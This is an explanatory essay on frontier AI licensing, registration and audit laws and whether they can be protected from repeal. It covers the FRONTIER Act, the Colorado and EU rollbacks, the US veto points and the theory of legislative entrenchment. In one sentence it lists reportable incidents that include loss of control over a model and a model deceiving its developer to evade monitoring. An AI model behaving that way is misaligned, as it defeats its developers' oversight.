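# Can Frontier AI Licensing and Audit Laws Be Protected from Repeal by a Legislative Majority?

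## Licensing, registration and audit of frontier AI, and what it means for them to survive

Frontier AI licensing and audit laws place safety duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Other laws require developers to register with a public authority, or allow outsiders to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. Legislatures normally pass these laws as ordinary statutes, which a later majority can repeal by the same procedure used to pass them. Entrenchment is any legal rule that makes a provision harder to repeal than an ordinary statute, such as a requirement that a constitutional clause be changed only by referendum. Whether entrenchment could or should protect AI safeguards depends a good deal on how the safeguards work.

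"Frontier AI" loosely means any generally capable model that performs near the state of the art, which is how Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed licensing proposal, uses the term. A statute needs a threshold that a company can check before it spends money on training, and lawmakers have mostly based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, often combined with a test of the developer's revenue. Salvador argues that compute correlates strongly with risk and that a developer can estimate it before development begins.

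But compute becomes a less reliable proxy for danger as methods improve, because developers can get dangerous capabilities from less of it. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and by late 2023 a model with seven billion outperformed it. A fixed compute threshold in a statute therefore becomes less accurate over time, even if nobody amends it.

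### What each instrument demands

A license is permission that a developer must get from a regulator before acting, and the regulator may refuse it. Registration requires a developer to notify an authority and appear on its list. The authority checks that the form is complete but does not judge the model. An audit is an outside examination of whether a developer meets its duties. It happens after those duties take effect and usually produces a report rather than an approval or refusal.

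A statute can word a registration requirement like a license. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, would forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. This is registration, because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the bill gives the official who receives it no power to reject a developer because its model looks dangerous.

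Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to recall products is an approval regulator "in all but name", since it has de facto control over what companies release in the first place. The argument has some merit, but it overlooks who has to act. Under a recall power, the regulator must find the evidence, issue the order and defend it in court, and the model stays on the market if it does nothing. A license requires the developer to make its case, so inaction by the regulator keeps the model off the market.

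Deadlines can weaken that default. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, the US Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe one. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster.

### How an approval regime would run

Salvador models his scheme on type certification, the process the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to approve new aircraft designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the scheme in five phases, and each phase would need approval before the next could begin.

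The process starts while the company is still deciding what to build, when it reports how much compute it plans to use. A project below 10^26 operations ordinarily needs to go no further, although the agency may include one that falls slightly short of that threshold or has an unusual design.

A company above the threshold then applies for a Training Authorization. The application sets out the model's design and training data, a timetable, the planned safety measures and the security of the data centers. The company also predicts how the model will perform at set points during training, called checkpoints, and gives a tolerance range for each prediction. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials examines the application. Salvador places this approval before training, rather than at release, because the model could be stolen before it is released. A trained model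 is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the whole model.

During training, which takes months, the agency compares the model's results with the forecast. If the results fall outside the forecast range, the company must revise its estimates, and the board can demand tighter security or halt the run. Meanwhile, the agency and the company prepare the tests for the finished model. The agency leads work on a Certification Basis, the list of requirements the model has to meet, and the company leads work on a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them.

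After training, the company runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If the model satisfies the whole list, the agency issues a deployment card that states the conditions for lawful release. Safety and security duties continue after that.

The analogy with aircraft is weakest for the Certification Basis. Aviation rules are concrete. For example, from 400 feet above the takeoff surface, a two-engine airplane must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Even with many such rules in place, the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions of its own. No comparable set of rules exists for AI models. Salvador concedes that highly specific requirements may miss important dangers while giving false assurance, and suggests that early versions lean toward broad principles. That is sensible engineering advice, but it makes the regime less durable, because a new government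 can change a standard that rests largely on an official's judgment by replacing the official.

Enforcement has gaps too. A company could understate its compute, report false test results, or quietly use an unapproved model inside its own offices.

### The law in December 2026

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, endorsed licensing before the US Senate, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework. American legislatures have so far taken a lighter approach.

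California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and adds registration. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

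The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. On Salvador's reasoning, this power moves the EU some way toward an approval system, although a provider still needs no permission to begin training.

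China comes closer to requiring a license, at least for release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that can shape opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the authorities review what companies submit, and companies generally wait for clearance before opening a service to the public, so the filing works much like a permit. The requirement applies to public services, not training runs, so a company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house does not need to file. None of the Californian, New York, European or Chinese rules therefore requires a license to train a frontier model, though other countries' rules may differ.

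The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would be the first comprehensive federal law on frontier models in the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties increase with a developer's size. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

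Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to examine whether it follows its own published safety framework. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit measures a developer against its own framework, a developer whose framework commits it to very little can pass.

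The FRONTIER Act fills part of that gap for very large developers with a separate examination by an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, and report at least every six months to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill licenses these organizations, not developers or their models. The test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which gives an optimistic assessor a lot of discretion.

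Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The category covers theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

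The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The steps run as follows:

- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
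- The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. The burden of justifying the order lies with the Secretary.
- The provisional order normally lapses after 45 days. To go further, the Secretary needs a written finding and must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect.
- A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that time.

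Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring up to ten years in prison. The power is considerable, but its timing favors the developer because an order ends unless an official keeps acting. A license requirement blocks a training run until the developer has a license, with no further action by officials.

One provision in the same section of the FRONTIER Act makes a mild attempt to control how future Congresses write their laws. It makes the emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law counts as authorizing such a restriction unless it expressly refers to this section. The provision protects developers from additional restriction rather than protecting the safeguards from repeal.

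The bill's path so far shows how quickly a change of majority can affect an AI law, even before it is enacted. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which also lists more drastic rival bills such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

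By then, Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, while Republicans still held the White House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would widen incident reporting, add audits of AI systems that help build their own successors, and override only less strict state laws.

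### The Example Act

Real statutes mix many devices, which makes it hard to see what any one of them contributes. An invented one is easier to work with. Suppose that a legislature passes the following law, here called the Example Act, as an ordinary statute:

1. No one may train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations without a license.
2. The agency shall keep a public register of all license holders and their licensed models.
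3. Every license holder shall undergo a yearly audit by an outside examiner.
4. An agency shall grant licenses, and shall withdraw them from holders who breach their duties.

The first and fourth clauses follow the approval literature, and the register and the audit resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The Example Act has no expiry date, no special majority for repeal and no constitutional backing, so any protection from repeal has to be added to it.

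### Three senses of survival

Suppose an election brings in a majority hostile to the Example Act. Ten years later, "the Act survived" could mean that its text is still in force, that its duties are still enforced, or that it still serves its purpose of lowering the chance that a frontier model causes a catastrophe.

Whether the text is in force is the easiest of these to check, since anyone can read the statute book, and it is what legal entrenchment directly protects. Enforcement is harder to check. The agency needs staff who can assess license applications, it has to refuse some, and auditors need access to the companies they audit. If the agency immediately approves every application, the four clauses can remain law, unchanged, without stopping any developer.

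Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could narrow the regime without any change to the statute by raising the compute, revenue and spending thresholds through regulation. The bill provides no matching power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, but one who sincerely thinks that few models are dangerous could release most developers from most duties.

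A licensing law can fail to serve its purpose even if its text stays in force and the agency enforces it fully. If efficiency keeps improving as it did between Gopher and its seven-billion-parameter successor, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold, where they need no license. Entrenchment would make this problem worse, because a law that is hard to repeal is usually hard to amend as well, and this one would need amending to keep serving its purpose.

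Conversely, if Congress passed a federal law that displaced SB 53 and imposed stronger duties, California's statute would lose much of its force, but its purpose would be better served. Keeping the statute on the books is therefore not enough to preserve the safeguard, and it is not always necessary.

People disagree in good faith about whether a law still serves its purpose, which makes purpose a difficult test of whether the law has survived. A majority that cuts audits from yearly to every third year may say that it is reducing paperwork so that inspectors can concentrate on the worst risks, while its opponents will say that it is gutting the law. Because catastrophes are rare, several years without one will not show who was right. The law's text is a poorer measure of what matters but a much better basis for a legal rule, since a court can tell whether a clause has been removed but cannot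 easily tell whether it still works.

A license requirement is also an odd thing to try to protect. It is a procedure that exists only in the law that prescribes it, unlike a seawall, which still holds back water after parliament repeals the act that paid for it. Developers cannot waive the requirement and the agency cannot abolish it, but the legislature can, because the procedure for making law ranks above the procedures that the law creates. A majority that repeals the Example Act breaks no rule and commits no abuse, because it follows the same steps that an earlier majority used to pass the Act.

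Salvador observes that the large-scale risks of AI fall on whole populations while developers and users collect most of the rewards, and offers this as a reason to regulate. The same imbalance suggests that some of the pressure for repeal will come from the companies a frontier law covers, which are few and well funded, and which know what a license costs them. The law protects everyone else, but most people will never notice the accidents it prevents.

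Any clause the legislature adds to the Example Act to prevent repeal would itself be part of an ordinary statute. If a fifth clause required a two-thirds vote to repeal the first four, a simple majority could try to repeal the fifth clause first and the other four afterward. A sixth clause protecting the fifth would have the same weakness.

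## How a majority can undo an AI law: repeal, replacement, delay and hollowing out

A majority that wants to be rid of the Example Act can go about it in four ways. It can repeal the Act, which means passing a new act that strikes out the four clauses and puts nothing in their place. It can replace them with other duties, usually lighter ones. It can delay the Act by leaving every clause alone and moving the date on which the duties begin. Or it can hollow the Act out: the clauses and the date stay as they are, but the agency loses the money, staff or enforcement it needs to make them count. (A government can also put a licensing regime to a new use, and a federal legislature can override a state's law, but those are separate problems.)

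Repeal, replacement and delay each take an ordinary act of the legislature, so they formally need the same votes, but the politics can differ a lot. For example, an amendment that changed the exponent in the Example Act's first clause from 26 to 28 would count as a replacement. It would raise the threshold a hundredfold, and perhaps no developer would need a license for some time, yet its sponsors could call it a technical update. Hollowing out often needs fewer votes than repeal, and sometimes none.

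### Counting the veto points

A veto point is any body or vote that can stop a change in the law. Parliamentary systems on the British model have few veto points. New Zealand abolished its upper house in 1950, so a government with a majority in the remaining chamber can repeal almost any law. In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop one that the House of Commons is determined to pass, and the monarch's assent is a formality. The Example Act would be safe in the United Kingdom while its supporters controlled the Commons, and the Lords could then delay its repeal for perhaps a year.

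In the United States, a federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature, though two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Most bills also cannot reach a final Senate vote until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate, a step called cloture. As Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026), 41 senators can therefore block a bill that most of the Senate supports, a tactic called the filibuster.

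By December 4, 2026, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans had at least 173 House seats and were favorites in the last two races, both Louisiana runoffs set for December 12. If every member votes and the Democrats vote together, the count for a new AI law in that Congress is as follows.

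| Step | Votes required | Democratic votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 42 to spare |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 5 to spare |
| House override of a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 short |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

So the largest House majority in more than thirty years cannot enact the Example Act alone. It needs four Republican senators, plus either President Trump's signature or enough additional Republicans to override his veto. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece, predicts that three Republican senators might cross over on a given bill but that a fourth almost never will, because that senator would face a well-financed primary challenger. The prediction is about Democratic priorities such as health insurance subsidies. It may be too pessimistic for frontier AI, where the main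 bill has had sponsors from both parties, though it becomes more plausible if Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte.

Suppose that the Example Act were already federal law, and that in 2028 its opponents won the House, the presidency and 54 Senate seats. Its supporters would still have 46 senators, five more than they need to block a repeal bill. If they had kept the presidency, they would need only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto.

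The veto points that make a law hard to enact therefore also make it hard to repeal. In December 2026 there is no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, so for now these veto points make it harder to pass one. If a licensing law did pass, the 60-vote rule that now impedes its supporters would help them defend it against repeal.

The filibuster may not last, because it is only a Senate rule. A simple majority can override it by setting a new precedent, a maneuver called the nuclear option. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. In January 2022, 48 senators voted to weaken the filibuster for voting rights legislation, but two Democrats joined the Republicans to defeat the change. Mesa reports that Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republican senators to abolish the filibuster, and that their leader, John Thune,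 repeatedly told him there were not enough votes.

The 60-vote rule is thus no safer than the Example Act's hypothetical fifth clause, but it has lasted, probably because senators expect to be in the minority again one day. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, called a rule change "very much a double-edged sword." Democrats are now considering five approaches to reform, but Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that even the most sweeping might achieve nothing before 2029, because Trump can veto bills. By then, reform might benefit the opponents of AI regulation instead.

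Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed a smaller reform that would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. Their package needs 67 votes. It would make it easier for a cross-party coalition to enact a frontier AI law or to repeal one.

### Routes that need only a simple majority

Some measures can pass the Senate with 51 votes. The best-known route is budget reconciliation, a procedure for spending and tax bills. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, advises on what qualifies. Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* recounts that in 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders argued for including a $15 minimum wage in the Democrats' economic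 package, but the parliamentarian ruled it out.

A license requirement for training runs would very likely fail the same test, so a hostile majority of 51 could not use reconciliation to delete it. But it might get much of what it wanted by cutting the penalty for violating the requirement instead. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama. Later that year they used a reconciliation bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which left the requirement to have insurance in the statute with nothing to enforce it.

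If the Example Act carried a fine for unlicensed training, opponents could try the same thing. Their argument would be weaker, because the insurance penalty had raised billions of dollars, while a fine that almost nobody pays has little effect on the budget. The agency's funding would be easier to cut. Under a 1974 budget law, the president can ask Congress to cancel money it has already appropriated, and the Senate can agree by a simple majority. In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $9 billion this way, with a Senate vote of 51 to 48. The cuts included the funding of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which began to wind down within weeks although the 1967 law that created it was still in force.

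Annual budgets are weaker still, because an agency that depends on them runs out of money if Congress does nothing, whereas a statute stays in force. The House majority, 41 senators or the president can each hold up the agency's budget, though none of them could repeal the law alone. In practice, Congress funds many agencies through one large spending bill, so withholding one regulator's money may mean risking a government shutdown. That gives an AI agency some protection, at least while it is too small to be worth the fight.

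The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recently finished federal regulation by a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the procedure matters mostly after a new president takes office. Rules finished in the closing months of one session get a new review period in the next, which lets Congress cancel an outgoing administration's last rules once its successor is in office. Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it.

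The Congressional Review Act lets a simple majority and a willing president cancel regulations, but not statutes. Frontier AI laws tend to leave a lot to regulation, as the FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds and Salvador's scheme does with its technical requirements. Legislators who leave more of a safeguard to regulation make more of it vulnerable to cancellation. After a cancellation, supporters of the rule would need 60 votes in the Senate to authorize a similar one.

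### No votes at all: Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a directive from the president to the federal government, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to report its training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order did not require a license or an outside audit, but it created the first federal reporting duty aimed at frontier models.

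Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, after it had been in force for nearly fifteen months. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting duty a standing quarterly requirement, but it never finalized the rule. A final rule would have given the duty a little more protection, since the new administration would have had to go through rulemaking again or ask Congress to cancel it. With Republicans in control of both chambers in early 2025, repeal might have taken a few months longer.

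Officials can also stop applying a statute without a vote. A regulator can decline to investigate, a prosecutor can decline to sue, and a president may be able to dismiss officials who insist on investigating or suing. Some of this happened to an AI law in Colorado, which the legislature also delayed and replaced.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes or substantially influences decisions about people's jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance or health care. The definition did not depend on training compute or catastrophic risk, so the law covered a frontier model only if it was used for such decisions.

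The law required developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact and review it every year. These duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. The House vote was 41 to 22 and the final Senate vote was 28 to 7, according to the official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democrats held both chambers and the governorship, and Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists only Democrats as sponsors. But about six House Democrats voted against the bill, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

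Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill in May 2024 with an unusual letter to the legislature. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes him asking industry leaders and others to use the intervening time to "fine tune the provisions." The twenty months between signature and start date were supposed to let companies prepare, but from the day he signed, Polis also treated them as time to renegotiate the law.

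Lawmakers tried and failed to amend the law in the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to try again. Members filed four bills, but neither the consumer advocates nor a divided business lobby could settle on one, as LexBlog reported. The bill that passed, SB25B-004, began as a full replacement of the 2024 provisions. A rival bill would have delayed the start date to August 2027 and limited the law to decisions about employment and public safety. Lawmakers could agree only on a new start date of June 30, 2026, which they enacted under the replacement bill's original title, "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems."

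The Senate voted 29 to 3 for the delay (Colorado General Assembly, *Floor Vote*, 2025), and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate sponsor of the 2024 act, voted with the majority. A postponement could win so widely after every substantive bill had failed because it needed the same number of votes as replacement but much less agreement. Supporters of the law preferred a late start to a weaker text, and opponents preferred a late start to an early one.

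The law was also short of dedicated money. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), a fiscal note on the postponement, states that agencies must request any funds for implementing the 2024 act through the annual budget process. The legislature could also have weakened the law by denying those requests, though it did not need to.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court, claiming that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause. The U.S. Justice Department then moved to join the case, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that supported the 2024 act. The state attorney general, the only official with power to enforce the law, filed a joint motion with xAI to delay enforcement instead of contesting an injunction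 at that stage. The court accepted the motion.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the resulting order barred the attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The bar also covered any act that replaced the 2024 law during the same session. The attorney general and xAI, with a judge's approval, had suspended enforcement of the statute without a vote in the legislature. The attorney general may have had good reason, since lawmakers were already working on a rewrite and litigation over the old text could have wasted effort.

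A task force convened by the governor had spent six months on a new framework when SB 26-189 was introduced in the Senate on May 1, 2026. Its prime sponsors there were Senate President James Coleman and Rodriguez, who was now Majority Leader and was repealing his own law. All four prime sponsors in the two chambers were Democrats. The bill passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, thirteen days after its introduction, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The old duties, which were due to take effect 47 days later, never applied to anyone.

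The new act's main duties begin on January 1, 2027. It differs from the old one as follows.

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Technical documentation for deployers | Required | Kept, in a simpler form |
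| Notice to people affected | Required | Kept, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
| Correction of data and human review | Required, with review where technically feasible | Kept, with review where commercially reasonable |
| AI's role in a decision that triggers the law | A "substantial factor" | Anything more than a trivial factor that affects the outcome |
| Banks | Exempt if their regulators' AI rules met set criteria | Covered |
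| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Observers disagree about how much the new act removed. EPIC regrets the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements." Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a corporate law firm, says the new act is far from deregulatory, citing its wider coverage and a rule that stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift liability for discrimination onto each other. Goodwin argues that companies that cannot pass on that liability may carry out the tests that the legislature no longer requires. Coleman defended the bill as the result of "years of work to find the right policy framework."

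For licensing and audit, though, the pattern of cuts is discouraging. The legislature removed the duties that made a company examine its system before anyone was harmed, which were the ones most similar to the Example Act's audit clause. It kept the duties to inform people, most of which matter after a decision has gone against someone. That trade may be reasonable in hiring, where a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a second look. It would be a poor one for frontier models, because a review after a catastrophe can't undo the harm.

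Requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, the most obvious form of entrenchment, would not have stopped Colorado from replacing its law. The threshold would have been 24 of 35 senators and 44 of 65 representatives, and both chambers easily exceeded it when they voted for the replacement. The 2024 act, with 41 votes in the House, would have failed the same test. Supermajority rules guard against a narrow hostile majority, but the party that had passed Colorado's AI Act also replaced it, with Republican help and under pressure from the governor, industry and the federal government. The sources do not show which of those pressures was decisive.

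### The European postponement

The European Union did something similar two months later, on a larger scale. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act puts duties on high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit, much as Colorado's law did. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them. Goodwin cites that agreement as part of the context in which Colorado acted.

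The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, the National Law Review reported that month. It moved the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The first set of duties had been six days from taking effect. The Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

An amendment of this kind has to clear the same veto points as the original AI Act. The European Commission must propose it, and both a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council must support it. A qualified majority means at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The process is demanding, and the institutions finished it just in time. One argument for delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. If a law depends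 on work that its own authorities have yet to finish, opponents have a respectable reason to postpone it.

### Is a law weakest before it takes effect?

Colorado and the EU suggest that an AI law is easier to undo before it takes effect. Until then, companies can only forecast the law's costs, and they are free to forecast high. They have not yet paid for the compliance staff and procedures that a repeal would waste, and regulators have no enforcement record to defend. The start date also gives opponents a deadline to organize around. If negotiations fail, as they did in Colorado in August 2025, a postponement is the one thing most participants can accept, and it gives them time to try again.

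The European postponement covered the high-risk duties, which had not yet started, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which were already in force. That difference in timing may not be why only the high-risk duties were delayed, because the two sets of rules apply to different businesses and rely on different standards.

Executive Order 14110 suggests the opposite. Its reporting duty had been in force for more than a year, yet it ended in a day, faster than either of the others was undone. There was no veto point to stop a president who disliked the order. Whether opponents can undo a safeguard at all seems to depend more on the number of veto points than on timing. Timing has more effect on which route they choose and how much support they can win.

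Three cases are too few to settle whether a law is safer once it is in force. They are also hard to interpret, because legislators give long lead times to demanding laws, which attract the most opposition anyway. California's SB 53 is in force and has survived, which fits that idea, but it requires much less of companies than a license would. New York's RAISE Act is still in its waiting period, with only weeks to go.

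A legislature could not avoid the problem by starting the Example Act on the day it passed, because the agency would have no experts to assess applications. It would have to stop all large training runs or approve them without assessment. Starting the clauses in stages looks more sensible, but the later stages could then be postponed. The EU staged its law and postponed the stages that had not yet begun. If the register opened within weeks, the audits followed, and the license started only once the agency had hired its staff, the license would be the clause most likely not to have started by the next election.

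## Whether a legislature can bind its successors by statute

Supporters of the Example Act might still include the fifth clause, which would require a two-thirds vote to repeal clauses 1 to 4, or 67 votes in a single chamber of 100. Because the fifth clause does not cover itself, a hostile majority of 55 could repeal it one day and the other four the next.

The UK House of Commons got around a two-thirds rule almost as quickly in 2019. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, a motion for an early election needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 434. On October 28 such a motion failed with 299 votes for and 70 against. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill got 438 votes but needed only a simple majority.

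Double entrenchment is meant to close this route by making the clause cover itself: "The legislature may repeal or amend clauses 1 to 5 only by a two-thirds vote." Monday's bill now needs 67 votes too. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the best-known defense of letting legislatures entrench statutes, Posner and Vermeule (2002) point out that no sixth clause is needed to protect the fifth.

The drafting solves less than it seems to, because the fifth clause is still part of a statute that perhaps 51 members passed and 55 now want to repeal. A footnote in the essay attributes this objection to the law professor David Strauss. If a legal system already accepts entrenched statutes, a two-step repeal breaks its rules even without self-reference, and if it does not, self-reference adds no protection.

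A majority could also get around all five clauses without changing them. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that wants to evade an entrenched ban on bicycles in a park. It could redefine newer bicycles as "shmicycles", rename the park a recreational area, or order the police to concentrate on litter. Similarly, opponents of the Example Act could declare that a training run split between two data centers counts as two runs, each below the threshold.

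Posner and Vermeule reply that courts routinely deal with evasion, for example in tax law. That is a fair answer to the redefinitions but a weaker one to the order to the police, because American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, under a presumption the Supreme Court set out in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

### The orthodox argument

The classic case against entrenchment comes from William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* on English law appeared in the 1760s. It runs as follows:

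1. Parliament holds the supreme power to make law, so it has no superior.
2. Every Parliament holds the same power as the one before it.
3. A Parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior.
4. Therefore no Parliament can bind a later one.

If two acts conflict, the later one prevails. Even without an explicit repeal, a court treats the later act as having repealed the earlier one by implication.

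A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1885 that there is no law Parliament cannot change. He added that a sovereign body cannot restrict its own powers by statute and remain sovereign. Parliament had declared parts of the acts of union with Scotland and Ireland permanent, but Dicey pointed out that later Parliaments had changed them anyway. For example, the union with Ireland was supposed to preserve the established Protestant church there forever, but Parliament disestablished it in 1869.

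Posner and Vermeule call these same acts "highly successful entrenchments", since they lasted longer than many constitutions. But a law can last because no majority wants to change it. Social Security in the United States has lasted since 1935 without any special legal protection. A better test of entrenchment is whether a law can withstand a majority that wants to change it, and in Ireland the majority succeeded in making the change.

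English judges extended the rule to procedure in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934). A 1919 act on compensation for land had provided that inconsistent provisions would have no effect. The Court of Appeal instead applied less generous terms from a 1925 housing act, and Lord Justice Maugham said that Parliament cannot bind itself even on the form of later legislation. On that view, the Example Act's fifth clause fails however its drafters word it.

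### Continuing and self-embracing sovereignty

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in the orthodox argument. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished two possible meanings of "supreme power". A legislature with *continuing* sovereignty can make or repeal any law at any time, so it cannot limit its successors. A legislature with *self-embracing* sovereignty can make any law, including one that permanently gives up part of its own power. Hart compared them to two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who is always omnipotent and one who can choose not to be.

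Neither continuing nor self-embracing sovereignty is contradictory, so Dicey could not show by logic alone that Parliament's sovereignty was continuing. Hart thought it was, but he based this on British practice, specifically on what he called the rule of recognition, the standard that judges and other officials actually use to decide what counts as law. If officials came to accept self-embracing sovereignty, a doubly entrenched clause could bind later Parliaments.

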